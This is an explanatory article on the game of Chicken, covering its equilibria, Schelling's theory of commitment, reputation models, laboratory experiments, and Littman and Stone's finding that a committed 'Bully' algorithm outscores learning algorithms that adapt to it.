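# Bullying and cooperation in the game of Chicken: why committed aggressors beat agents that adapt

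## The game of Chicken and its two unequal equilibria

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player can give way or stand firm. A player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but if both stand firm, both get the worst result in the game. The name comes from a contest between drivers that Bertrand Russell described in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Two drivers speed toward each other along a white line in the middle of a road, and the first to leave the line becomes an object of contempt.

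Russell was thinking of nuclear brinkmanship, and students of international politics still learn the game that way. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes nuclear crises as games of Chicken because both states want to avoid a war and each gains if the other backs down. Biologists study the same game under the names Hawk-Dove, for animals that contest a territory or a mate, and snowdrift. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the snowdrift game with two people in a car on a blocked road. Either can get out and shovel. Each would rather stay warm in the car while the other digs, but if the other refuses, digging alone is better than staying stuck.

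Computer scientists began studying Chicken because it poses a problem for programs that learn from experience or reason about an opponent. A program that adapts sensibly to its opponent will learn to avoid crashes. If the opponent never gives way, the program can avoid crashes only by giving way every time.

### Payoffs and safe choices

Each player has four possible payoffs. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) uses the values below, which we call the standard payoffs, in an experiment that matches learning programs against stubborn ones. In each cell, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

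| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the table have no unit and represent how much a driver wants each outcome. The two drivers choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. Treating a contest that lasts several seconds as a single decision leaves out bluffing, late swerves and the growing risk of an accident. The table also makes the crash mild, only half a point worse than yielding.

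A driver's *security level* is the highest average payoff the driver can guarantee whatever the other driver does. Swerving brings either 3 or 1.5, going straight can bring as little as 1, and tossing a coin between the two guarantees an average of only 1.25, so the security level is 1.5. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) gives the general rule for Chicken that a player who backs down against an aggressor earns exactly the security level.

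### The equilibria of a single round

A *best response* is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best response is always the opposite of the other driver's action. If the other driver swerves, going straight earns 3.5 and swerving earns 3. If the other driver goes straight, swerving earns 1.5 and going straight earns 1.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing course alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built the theory for players who act independently and cannot communicate or form coalitions, which rules out a promise between the drivers before the race. Going through the table cell by cell gives the following:

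- If both go straight, either driver can move from 1 to 1.5 by swerving, so the crash is not an equilibrium.
- If A goes straight and B swerves, A would drop from 3.5 to 3 by swerving and B would drop from 1.5 to 1 by going straight. Neither wants to change, and this is an equilibrium.
- The same holds with the drivers exchanged.
- If both swerve, each earns 3, but either could have had 3.5 by going straight. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium.

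Mutual swerving is the fairest outcome in the table, but it is unstable in a single round, and the two stable outcomes are unequal. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains only half a point over mutual swerving, and the other driver loses a point and a half.

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) presents an argument that rational players need not give in to this temptation. Two equally rational players in identical positions, it holds, should each expect the other to arrive at the same strategy, and so should choose the strategy that is best if both adopt it. With the standard payoffs, if both drivers swerve with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This rises until *p* reaches 1, where it equals 3, so both should swerve for certain. The game theorist Ken Binmore had objected that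 older arguments of this kind turn two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can still randomise and end up choosing different actions. Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to opponents who reason in the same way. A driver who will go straight no matter what breaks the symmetry, and the best reply to that driver is still to swerve.

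There is a further equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Suppose B goes straight with probability *q*. Then A can expect

- 3(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q* = 3 − 1.5*q* from swerving, and
- 3.5(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3.5 − 2.5*q* from going straight.

The two are equal when *q* is one half. A then has no reason to prefer either action, and if A also tosses a coin, B is indifferent too. In this *mixed equilibrium* each driver goes straight half the time and earns 2.25 on average, and a quarter of all encounters end in a crash. If both swerved, each would earn 3. That would be a *Pareto improvement*, meaning a change that makes at least one player better off and no one worse off, but the drivers cannot achieve it by tossing coins privately. A signal that both can see, such as a traffic light, can do better than independent randomising, and theorists call a stable arrangement of that kind a *correlated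 equilibrium*.

However, mutual swerving is not a Pareto improvement on the unequal equilibria, because the driver who was going straight would lose half a point. This is the first thing that protects a bully. An outcome can leave one player at the security level and still be Pareto efficient, because no other outcome raises the loser's payoff without lowering the winner's.

A one-sided concession can also lower the players' combined payoff. With the standard payoffs, the drivers total 6 points if both swerve and 5 if only one does. In other versions of Chicken, the winner's and loser's payoffs add up to as much as the pair would get from mutual swerving, or more. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 379 Chicken scenarios and assign the payoffs for *GT-HarmBench*, a test of how language models handle high-stakes conflicts. Mutual restraint gave the highest total in 61% of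 the scenarios, tied with a one-sided concession in 33%, and gave a lower total in about 6%. Where the two tie, a successful bully takes from the other player without reducing the total, and only crashes reduce it.

The break-even point of one half also depends on the payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), both players favor the same action, each choosing it with probability nine tenths. If the crash payoff falls from 1 to 0, swerving becomes the better choice once the other driver is more than 25% likely to go straight. If it falls to −10, the threshold is about 4%. The worse the crash, the less convincing a threat has to be before a sensible driver gives way. But the driver making the threat would suffer the same crash, and so has the same reason to worry about an opponent who might not yield.

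Two players are unlikely to stay at the mixed equilibrium. If A starts to go straight 60% of the time, B earns 2.1 by swerving and 2.0 by going straight, so B swerves more often. Once B goes straight only 40% of the time, A earns 2.5 by going straight and 2.4 by swerving, so A goes straight even more often. A small lead grows until one driver always goes straight and the other always yields. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) confirms for Chicken in general that the unequal equilibria are stable and the mixed one is a dividing line between them. Biologists often treat the mixed equilibrium as the natural solution instead, because they have in mind a large population of interchangeable animals, where none has a fixed role as aggressor or yielder. Two particular players who meet repeatedly can fall into such roles, and the payoffs don't determine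 which of them gets the better one.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. It closely resembles Chicken because in both games two players do well if both hold back, but each can do even better by attacking a player who holds back. Littman and Stone's paper includes a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs differ from the standard ones in a single number.

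In the example auction, two bidders compete every day for two items, each worth $4 to either of them. Bidding on an item opens at $1 and stops at $3. A restrained bidder bids on one item, a different one for each bidder, and a greedy bidder bids on both. An item with one bidder costs $1 and yields a profit of $3. If both bidders want the same item, the price rises to $3 and chance decides who gets it, so each has an expected profit of 50 cents. A greedy bidder facing a restrained one therefore makes $3.50 and leaves the other with 50 cents, while two greedy bidders make $1 each.

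| What a player does | Payoff in Chicken | Payoff in the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a player who holds back | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Holds back, as does the other | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back against an attacker | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacks, as does the other | 1 | 1 |

In the auction, attacking is a *dominant strategy* because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 3.5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0.5 if the other attacks. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes the order of payoffs as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, with *T* for the temptation to attack a cooperator, *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation, *P* for the punishment of mutual attack and *S* for the sucker who cooperates alone. Chicken swaps only the last two, so its order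 is *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*.

That exchange determines whether bullying works. A bidder who announces a plan to be greedy every day gains nothing, because the other bidder's best reply is to be greedy as well, and both make $1. In Chicken, the best reply to an attacker is to yield, and the attacker collects 3.5. A driver who answers aggression by going straight earns 1 instead of 1.5, whereas a bidder who fights back earns 1 instead of 0.5. Retaliation is therefore in the victim's interest in the auction but not in Chicken, at least within a single round, where no future behaviour is at stake.

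*On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* distinguishes Chicken from the Prisoner's Dilemma by what happens after the first attack. In Chicken, one player exploiting the other is an equilibrium, so the exploitation can continue once it starts, which gives each player a strong incentive to attack first. Hutter (2020) studies programs that can predict each other's moves in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, and attributes the difficulty of Chicken to the choice between equilibria, since each player prefers a different one. People who want cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma have to overcome the temptation to attack. In Chicken they also have to settle who would yield if cooperation broke down, and a player who expects to win that dispute has less to gain from a fair agreement.

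A conflict can be a game of Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on how much damage a fight does. Suppose two evenly matched animals compete for a resource worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by *C*. An animal that fights back against an attacker gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average, and one that retreats gets nothing. Retreating is therefore better when *C* is greater than *V*, which makes the game Chicken. When *C* is less than *V*, fighting back is better and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

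### Bullies, responsive agents and retaliators

Three types of player matter most here. A *bully* always goes straight and counts on the other player to adapt. A *responsive agent* settles on the best response to the behaviour it observes or predicts, so it yields to a bully. A *retaliator* swerves with players who swerve and goes straight against those who don't, even though this means crashing when it meets a bully.

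The idea of a retaliator comes from biology, where the name "Bully" can mislead. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated animals that could fight with conventional or dangerous tactics. Their "Retaliator" starts with conventional tactics and turns dangerous if the opponent does. Their "Bully" attacks the meek but retreats when an opponent keeps hitting back. A driver who never swerves corresponds to their "Hawk", which always uses dangerous tactics and stops only when it is badly hurt or its opponent has fled. Maynard Smith and Price found that the best strategy against a Hawk was to retreat at once.

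A responsive agent would do just that. It takes the other player's conduct as given and picks the reply with the highest payoff, which is what game theorists ordinarily mean by acting rationally. Yet against a bully, which ignores what the other player does, it earns 1.5 while the bully earns 3.5. If adapting is rational, why does the player who refuses to adapt earn more?

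## How a commitment to go straight changes the game

A player who refuses to adapt earns more because only the other player can then prevent a crash. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point, arguing in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Skill and freedom of action can be handicaps in a negotiation, because the other side knows that a flexible bargainer would rather concede than lose the deal.

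In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000, which the seller would accept if there were no prospect of more. If the buyer merely calls $16,000 his final offer, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to go higher, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse, and he never has to pay the forfeit.

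The best-known example of a driver committing to go straight comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes the passage from Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), in which a skilful player gets into the car drunk, puts on very dark glasses and, at high speed, throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schelling's driver just speeds up until it is too late to stop. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A bargainer who wants to win should lose that power first and make sure the other side knows.

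### Chicken with a first mover

A thrown steering wheel turns Chicken into a game with an order of play. Driver A chooses first, and driver B chooses after seeing what A has done. Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last decision and working back to the first. With the standard payoffs, the steps are these:

- If A has gone straight, B earns 1.5 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so B swerves.
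- If A has swerved, B earns 3.5 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so B goes straight.
- A can foresee both replies. Going straight will bring A 3.5 and swerving will bring 1.5, so A goes straight.

A gets 3.5 and B gets 1.5. Economists call a player in A's position a *Stackelberg leader*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before a rival does. The leader commits first, choosing the strategy that gives it the highest payoff when the other player makes a best response.

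When the drivers chose simultaneously, the game had three equilibria and the payoffs did not favour either driver. When A moves first, A goes straight and B swerves. B does worse despite knowing A's move and still having both actions available, because A can count on B to swerve rather than crash. Mutual swerving, worth 3 to each, is no longer a possible result, since B would go straight if A swerved. A leader in a single round of Chicken therefore can't expect the follower to copy a swerve.

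B could try to reverse the roles by announcing, before A moves, a plan to go straight whatever A does. If A believed the announcement, A's best response would be to swerve, and neither driver would then want to change plans, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. But if A went straight anyway, B would abandon the plan, because B would get 1.5 by swerving and only 1 by going straight. Backward induction rules out equilibria that rest on such plans, and game theorists call the ones that survive *subgame perfect*. To make the announcement work, B would need a way to be bound by it.

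### What makes a commitment work

*A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as a signal, sent before play, that makes an action relatively more profitable for the sender and makes the receiver more confident that the sender will take it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of a firm intention, and it excludes a driver who privately resolves never to swerve, because that driver sends no signal.

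A commitment to go straight can change the other driver's choice only if that driver sees it, which Kahn made a condition of the steering-wheel trick. If B is looking away when A throws the wheel out of the window, B will choose as before, and A has only given up the ability to react. A then wins only if B was going to swerve anyway. Schelling adds that a player can resist a threat by being out of reach when the message comes. This helps only if the person making the threat learns in time that the message won't get through, because once A has no wheel, B's not knowing about it protects neither driver.

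B also has to believe what A signals. Shouting "I won't swerve" changes nobody's payoffs, and a driver who plans to swerve at the last moment can shout it too. Schelling observes that a truly obstinate person has an advantage over a sophisticated negotiator trying to look obstinate. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot.

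It also matters whether A can take the commitment back. Schelling describes a commitment as a penalty that players attach to every course of action except the one they have chosen, so we can calculate how large the penalty must be. If B goes straight, A earns 1 by going straight and, without a penalty, 1.5 by swerving. A penalty of 0.3 would reduce the payoff from swerving to 1.2, so A would still swerve. B can work this out too and has no reason to yield. Only a penalty above 0.5 makes A prefer to go straight. If the crash payoff were −100, the penalty would have to exceed 101.5, so a worse crash requires a much stronger commitment.

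A penalty collected by a third party is also weak because the other player can pay the third party to waive it. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The seller and the third party would both gain, and the buyer would no longer be committed. A bet with many people would be harder to cancel. A change in the crash payoff can also commit a driver, as a penalty does. Schelling suggests, half in jest, that the right of way belongs to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident.

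Finally, a player must commit before the other does. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final, so whoever says them first wins. But if a buyer and seller bargain by post and an oath binds its writer on signing, both can sign before either receives the other's letter. They are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Similarly, two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment crash and earn 1 each.

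### Commitments and threats

A commitment to go straight fixes what a player will do, whereas a *threat* fixes how a player will react if the other player does something unwelcome. In Schelling's usage, the reaction must also be one that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time comes. A shopkeeper who says he will report trespassers to the police is giving a warning rather than a threat if he would want to call the police anyway.

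Suppose A can respond to B's action and can bind itself to the rule "I will swerve if you swerve and go straight if you go straight". B now gets 3 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so B swerves and both drivers get 3. A needs to be bound by both parts of the rule, because in each case A gets half a point less by following it than by breaking it. If B goes straight, A carries out the threat and gets 1 from the crash, when swerving would give it 1.5. If B swerves, A also swerves and gets 3, when going straight would give it 3.5. Schelling would call this second part of the rule a promise.

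In Chicken, A can make B yield with a threat alone, whereas with some other payoffs a threat works only if a promise comes with it. If A drops the promise and goes straight whatever B does, B still gets more by yielding (1.5) than by going straight (1), and A gets 3.5 instead of 3. Dropping the promise is what makes A a bully rather than a retaliator. In a single round, a player who can adopt any binding rule and cares only about its own payoff will choose the bully's.

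A successful threat never has to be carried out so, as Schelling points out, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it at least as much as the target. A driver in an expensive new car can threaten to ram an old one, as long as the other driver believes the threat.

### How sure the committed player must be

So far B has always yielded to a visible commitment. In practice B may be distracted, stubborn, or already committed. Schelling allowed for this by supposing that a player might make a mistake or misjudge the other's payoffs, in which case the committed player has to go through with the crash. Let *y* be the probability that B yields. A driver who commits to going straight earns 3.5 if B yields and 1 if not, so the expected payoff is

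3.5*y* + 1(1 − *y*) = 1 + 2.5*y*.

Whether committing is worth the risk depends on what A would otherwise have earned. In the mixed equilibrium each driver averages 2.25, so A does better by committing when *y* is above 0.5. If both drivers would otherwise have swerved, for 3 points each, *y* must be above 0.8. If A would otherwise have yielded, for 1.5 points, *y* only needs to be above 0.2. Bullying is therefore a poor gamble for a player with a dependable cooperative partner, but a much better one for a player who expects to yield.

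If the crash payoff is −100, the expected payoff from committing becomes 3.5*y* − 100(1 − *y*), or 103.5*y* − 100. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver now goes straight only about once in 200 encounters and earns about 2.99 on average. The table shows how likely the other driver must be to yield for A to break even.

| What A would get without committing | Crash payoff of 1 | Crash payoff of −100 |
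|---|---|---|
| The yielder's payoff, 1.5 | 20% | 98.1% |
| The mixed equilibrium | 50% | 99.51% |
| Mutual swerving, 3 | 80% | 99.52% |

Because a crash is so bad, B should swerve if there is more than about a 0.5% chance that A will go straight. But for committing to be worthwhile, A has to be more than 99.5% sure that B has noticed the commitment and will respond sensibly. If one opponent in a hundred fails to yield, A's expected payoff from committing is about 2.47, which is less than A would get if both swerved.

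Poor visibility can also keep *y* below 1. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* analyses players who see each other's choices only with some probability. Suppose B sees A's commitment with probability *v*, swerves if it does, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. B then yields with probability 0.5 + 0.5*v*, and A's expected payoff under the standard payoffs is 2.25 + 1.25*v*. A commitment that B never sees gives A no more than the mixed equilibrium does. A does better than under mutual swerving only if B sees the commitment more than 60% of the time.

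### Reputation in place of a steering wheel

Someone who plays repeatedly can use a record of standing firm as a commitment. Schelling gives the example of a union that bargains with many employers. If it backs down at one plant, managers elsewhere will hear of it and expect the same treatment, so the union stands to lose more than the wages at that plant. A manager who deals with only that union has no other negotiations to point to.

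*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, 1989) proved how much such a reputation can be worth. In its model, one long-lived player faces a succession of opponents, who each play a single round. Each opponent knows what happened in all the earlier rounds and thinks there is a small chance that the long-lived player is an obstinate type that always takes the same action. An ordinary long-lived player can imitate that type, and if it is patient enough, its average payoff in any equilibrium is at least close to what a Stackelberg leader would get.

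Suppose opponents in Chicken initially think there is a 1% chance that the long-lived driver is obstinate, meaning that it never swerves. With the standard payoffs, an opponent will go straight only if it thinks the driver is at most 50% likely to do the same. If the driver does go straight, later opponents must at least double their estimate that it is obstinate, because it has done something that an obstinate driver always does and that the opponent considered at most 50% likely. The estimate rises from 1% to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, so after six crashes every later opponent will swerve. Over 100 rounds, the driver earns at least 6 points from the crashes and 329 from the other 94 rounds, an average of 3.35 per round.

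With a crash payoff of −100, the driver would not need the six crashes. An opponent should then swerve if the chance of meeting a driver who goes straight is above 0.5%, and the initial suspicion is already 1%. The opponents behave sensibly throughout, because each plays only once and would gain nothing from teaching the driver not to bully.

A long-lived opponent might also want a reputation for obstinacy. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) studied two people who must agree on how to divide a sum of money and who both lose from delay. Each may be obstinate and insist on a fixed share. Ordinary bargainers pretend to be obstinate, which leads to a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it seems that the obstinacy is real.

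In this model, small differences in reputation matter a great deal. Suppose two equally patient bargainers demand equal shares, but one has a 2% chance of being obstinate and the other a 1% chance. The one with the weaker reputation then gives in immediately half the time. If their reputations are equal, neither gives in at the start, and delay can use up everything they were fighting over. For example, when both demand 70% of the money, an ordinary bargainer can expect to end up with the equivalent of 30%, the same as from surrendering immediately. Reputation therefore helps much more against a series of strangers than against an opponent who can build one too.

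Keeping up a reputation also limits what a player can do later. The Globe and Mail column argues that when political leaders threaten escalation and then back down, others stop believing them. To restore their credibility, the leaders may eventually have to carry out a threat they would have preferred to avoid.

### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments on repeated Chicken go back to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's *The Game of Chicken* (1966). They had pairs of players face each other over many rounds and varied the penalty for a crash. Players swerved more often when the penalty was larger, which fits the calculation above, where a worse crash makes going straight riskier. But because the same two people kept meeting, players may also have swerved to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

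People can take on unequal roles without any explicit commitment. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, participants played Hawk-Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time, earning money at a rate that depended on the current choices. When the experimenters matched everyone within a single population, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When they kept the payoffs the same but split the same people into two populations and matched each person only with members of the other population, play moved clearly toward an equilibrium in which one population was aggressive and the other yielded.

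*Bidding to Commit* (Barclay, 2017) tested commitment in a Hawk-Dove game where one player in each pair could not change an action after playing it, while the other could still respond. The committed players got their preferred outcome more often. When participants bid for roles, most wanted the committed role, although they bid slightly less than it was worth.

A more detailed test separates the effect of a binding commitment from that of mere talk. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010), in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, recruited 144 students at the University of Granada. Each player earned €5 if both swerved and €2 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got €4 and the other got €8. One player, the responder, first chose a rule for answering each of the other player's possible actions. The other player then chose whether to swerve or go straight.

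The experimenters varied what the responder could say beforehand. Some responders could send no message. Others could reveal the rule they had actually chosen, which made the message binding. The rest could announce any rule, true or false. Backward induction predicts that the other player will go straight and take the €8 unless the responder can make a binding announcement. If the responder can, they should announce that they will go straight whatever the other player does, and the other player should yield.

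The participants played a single round and then ten more that they had not expected. They kept their roles but never met the same partner twice, so they could gain experience without building a reputation with anyone. In the initial round, the messages made no significant difference, and responders got their best outcome in 46% to 48% of pairs. By the last round, the results differed depending on which messages responders could send.

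| Outcome in the last round | No messages | Binding messages | Non-binding messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder gets €8, other player €4 | 20% | 62% | 14% |
| Responder gets €4, other player €8 | 20% | 7% | 68% |
| Both swerve, €5 each | 0% | 24% | 4% |
| Crash, €2 each | 60% | 7% | 14% |

Responders earned an average of €6.60 when their messages were binding and €4.30 when they were not. Crashes were also far less common with binding messages than without messages, though only 15 pairs played in that condition. Both players swerved in 24% of pairs. A responder could secure €8 by promising to go straight regardless, or €5 for each player by promising to match the other's action. Over the ten rounds, about one responder in six chose to match. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar suggest that this offered a safe and satisfactory result without a fight over who would get more.

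Responders often lied when their messages were not binding. About two thirds of those who sent a message had chosen the best-response rule, which meant yielding to an aggressive opponent. Hardly any of them admitted it, and most claimed they would match the other player's action or go straight regardless. The other players swerved after only 27% of these messages.

Among responders who could bind themselves, the proportion who committed to going straight whatever happened rose from about 50% in the first five of the ten rounds to 71% in the last five. With experience, their opponents also became more likely to give way to a message. When messages were not binding, the rate at which opponents swerved fell from 30% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

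## Why learning algorithms give way to a bully

In the Granada experiment, people learned over ten rounds to give way to opponents who had bound themselves to going straight. A learning program can come to do the same without receiving any message. If its opponent never swerves, it learns from its own payoffs that swerving is better than crashing.

Littman and Stone demonstrated this in 2001. Their interest came from US government auctions of radio spectrum, where the law treats explicit talk between bidders as collusion, but bidders can still threaten each other through their bids. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, their set of slides on the same work, gives the example of two bidders competing for licence 63. One of them bids $1.1 million for licence 37, which the other was winning for $1 million, and at the same time bids $13,000,037 for licence 63. The bidder is using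 the last two digits to warn its rival that it stands to lose licence 37 if it keeps competing for licence 63.

To study programs that could negotiate like this, Littman and Stone wrote some leaders and some followers. The followers are *naive learners*, which look for the best response to an opponent but treat it as a fixed part of the environment.

### How Bully chooses an action

Bully is the simpler of the two leaders that Littman and Stone built. It knows both players' payoffs. For each of its own actions *i*, it works out the follower's best response, *j*(*i*). It then picks the action that pays best after that response:

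*i*\* = the action *i* that maximises *M*₁(*i*, *j*(*i*)),

where *M*₁ is the leader's payoff table. If the follower has two equally good responses, Bully assumes that it will choose the one that is worse for Bully. The program does this calculation once and then repeats the same action in every round, whatever the opponent does. It is a Stackelberg leader that never randomises.

The rule does not always pick the action that looks strongest. Stone and Littman's slides contain a game with these payoffs, the leader's first:

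| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

In every column, Bottom gives the leader at least as high a payoff as Top. But a follower answers Bottom with Middle, which gives the leader 2, and answers Top with Right, which gives the leader 6, so Bully plays Top. In Chicken, Bully always goes straight, as a driver who moves first would, because the other driver's best response is to swerve.

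### What the learner learns

The followers in the experiment used *Q-learning*, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much it will earn in total if it takes a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × the highest *Q* for the next round).

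Here *r* is the payoff just received. The learning rate *α* sets how far one round moves the estimate, and Littman and Stone used 0.1. The discount *γ* sets the weight of future payoffs, and at their value of 0.9 each round counts 90% as much as the one before it.

Suppose a learner starts with both estimates at zero and meets Bully. It goes straight in the first round, crashes and earns 1, so its estimate for going straight becomes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In the second round it swerves and earns 1.5. Its estimate for swerving becomes 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.159, which is already higher. The estimates keep growing as the learner takes account of more future rounds, and they settle where another round no longer changes them:

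- Swerving: 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.
- Going straight: 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5.

The figure for going straight covers one crash followed by a return to swerving, so the gap of 0.5 is the loss from a single crash. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a long run of crashes might make the opponent give in. This is not a mistake against Bully, because Bully never gives in and the learner can do no better than always swerve.

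### The experiment in Chicken

Littman and Stone tested two versions of the learner, one with no memory and one that remembered its own previous action and kept separate estimates for rounds after it swerved and rounds after it went straight. Both versions chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%, so that they could discover when an action they had neglected became the better one. Littman and Stone repeated each 30,000-round match 100 times and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds.

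The table shows the average payoff of each column's strategy against each row's learner. Godfather, the second leader, is a retaliator that swerves as long as its opponent does.

| Against | Memoryless learner | Learner with memory | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless learner | 2.452 | 2.535 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Learner with memory | 2.391 | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

Bully earned the most against both learners. It fell short of 3.5 only because the learners kept experimenting. Half of their random actions were to go straight, so they crashed into Bully in 5% of rounds. That gives Bully an average of 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives each learner about 1.475. Memory made no difference, because Bully's next action never depends on anything the learner remembers.

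Two memoryless learners averaged about 2.45 against each other, with a standard deviation of 0.70 between matches. Littman and Stone explain that such pairs fall at random into one of the two unequal equilibria. If one player wins throughout and both experiment 10% of the time, the winner earns 3.35 and the loser 1.55, which average to 2.45. But permanent roles in every match would have produced a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs probably swapped roles during the last 5,000 rounds.

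Two learners with memory did much better, averaging 2.87 each with hardly any variation between matches. Constant mutual swerving would have given them 2.95 after allowing for random actions. The result surprised Littman and Stone because these learners remember only their own last action, so they cannot make threats, which require reacting to what the opponent did. From a preliminary look at the matches, Littman and Stone concluded that the cooperation kept breaking down and recovering. One learner tries going straight and gains at first, but the other adapts, the gain disappears, and the first goes back to swerving. Eventually it loses its record of why going straight was a bad idea and tries again. The cycle takes a few dozen rounds. Two naive learners can therefore come close to cooperating in Chicken, but their cooperation depends on each adapting to the other. Bully doesn't adapt, so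 a learner facing it never gains by going straight and settles into yielding.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, a simulation study published in 2026, reports a similar result with a different kind of learner. One of its simulated players, called an "aware human", chooses by Bully's rule but weighs losses more heavily than gains, as people tend to. Over 50,000 rounds of Chicken, this inflexible player had a large advantage over Q-learners, which had to adapt to it. In this version of the game, both players get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. In a second version, the learners remembered what both players had done in the previous two rounds. They still gave way to the inflexible player, although with most settings they averaged about 0, the payoff of mutual swerving, when they played each other.

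The same simulation includes a game in which two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. If they go separately, each gets 0. If they go together, the one whose favourite they attend gets 3 and the other gets 2. Without memory, every learner that met the inflexible player ended up at that player's favourite event. The learner still gets two thirds of what the inflexible player gets, so giving way does it little harm.

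### Games where stubbornness gains nothing, or helps both

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully always attacks, and the learners respond by attacking too. Littman and Stone used payoffs of 3 each for cooperation, 1 each for mutual attack, 5 for attacking a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with an attacker. Against constant attack, the learner's estimates settle at 10 for attacking and 9 for cooperating. Bully earned 1.20 against both learners, and the excess over 1 again came from the learners' random actions (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20). Bully did no better than the learners against each other, whereas Godfather earned 2.95 against the learner with memory.

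In another game, called assurance, each player wants to match what the other does. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the other gets 2. Two memoryless learners averaged 1.43 because they often settled on mutual defection. Bully's rule makes it cooperate here, and it earned 2.85 against both learners, which earned about 2.95. A learner can therefore do better with a leader that won't adapt than with another learner. Whether the leader's refusal to adapt harms the follower depends on which player's favourite outcome results from the follower's best response.

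### Learners with a guarantee

Could a better learner than Q-learning avoid this outcome? Computer scientists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the difference between what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round and what it actually earned. A *no-regret learner*'s total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Several well-known algorithms achieve this against any opponent.

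A guarantee that a learner will have low regret also guarantees a high average payoff for a bully who always goes straight, because the learner's best single action against the bully is to swerve, and every crash adds half a point of regret. If the learner's total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it has crashed no more than 200 times, and the bully has averaged at least 3.45 points per round. If its regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000, the bully has averaged at least 3.495.

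This happens because a learner that minimises regret compares its earnings with what it would have earned if its opponent's moves had stayed the same. If a learner goes straight in every round against a retaliator, which goes straight in reply, each earns 1 per round. Regret is calculated as if the retaliator would still go straight when the learner swerved, which would earn the learner 1.5. But the retaliator would have swerved too, and the learner would have earned close to 3.

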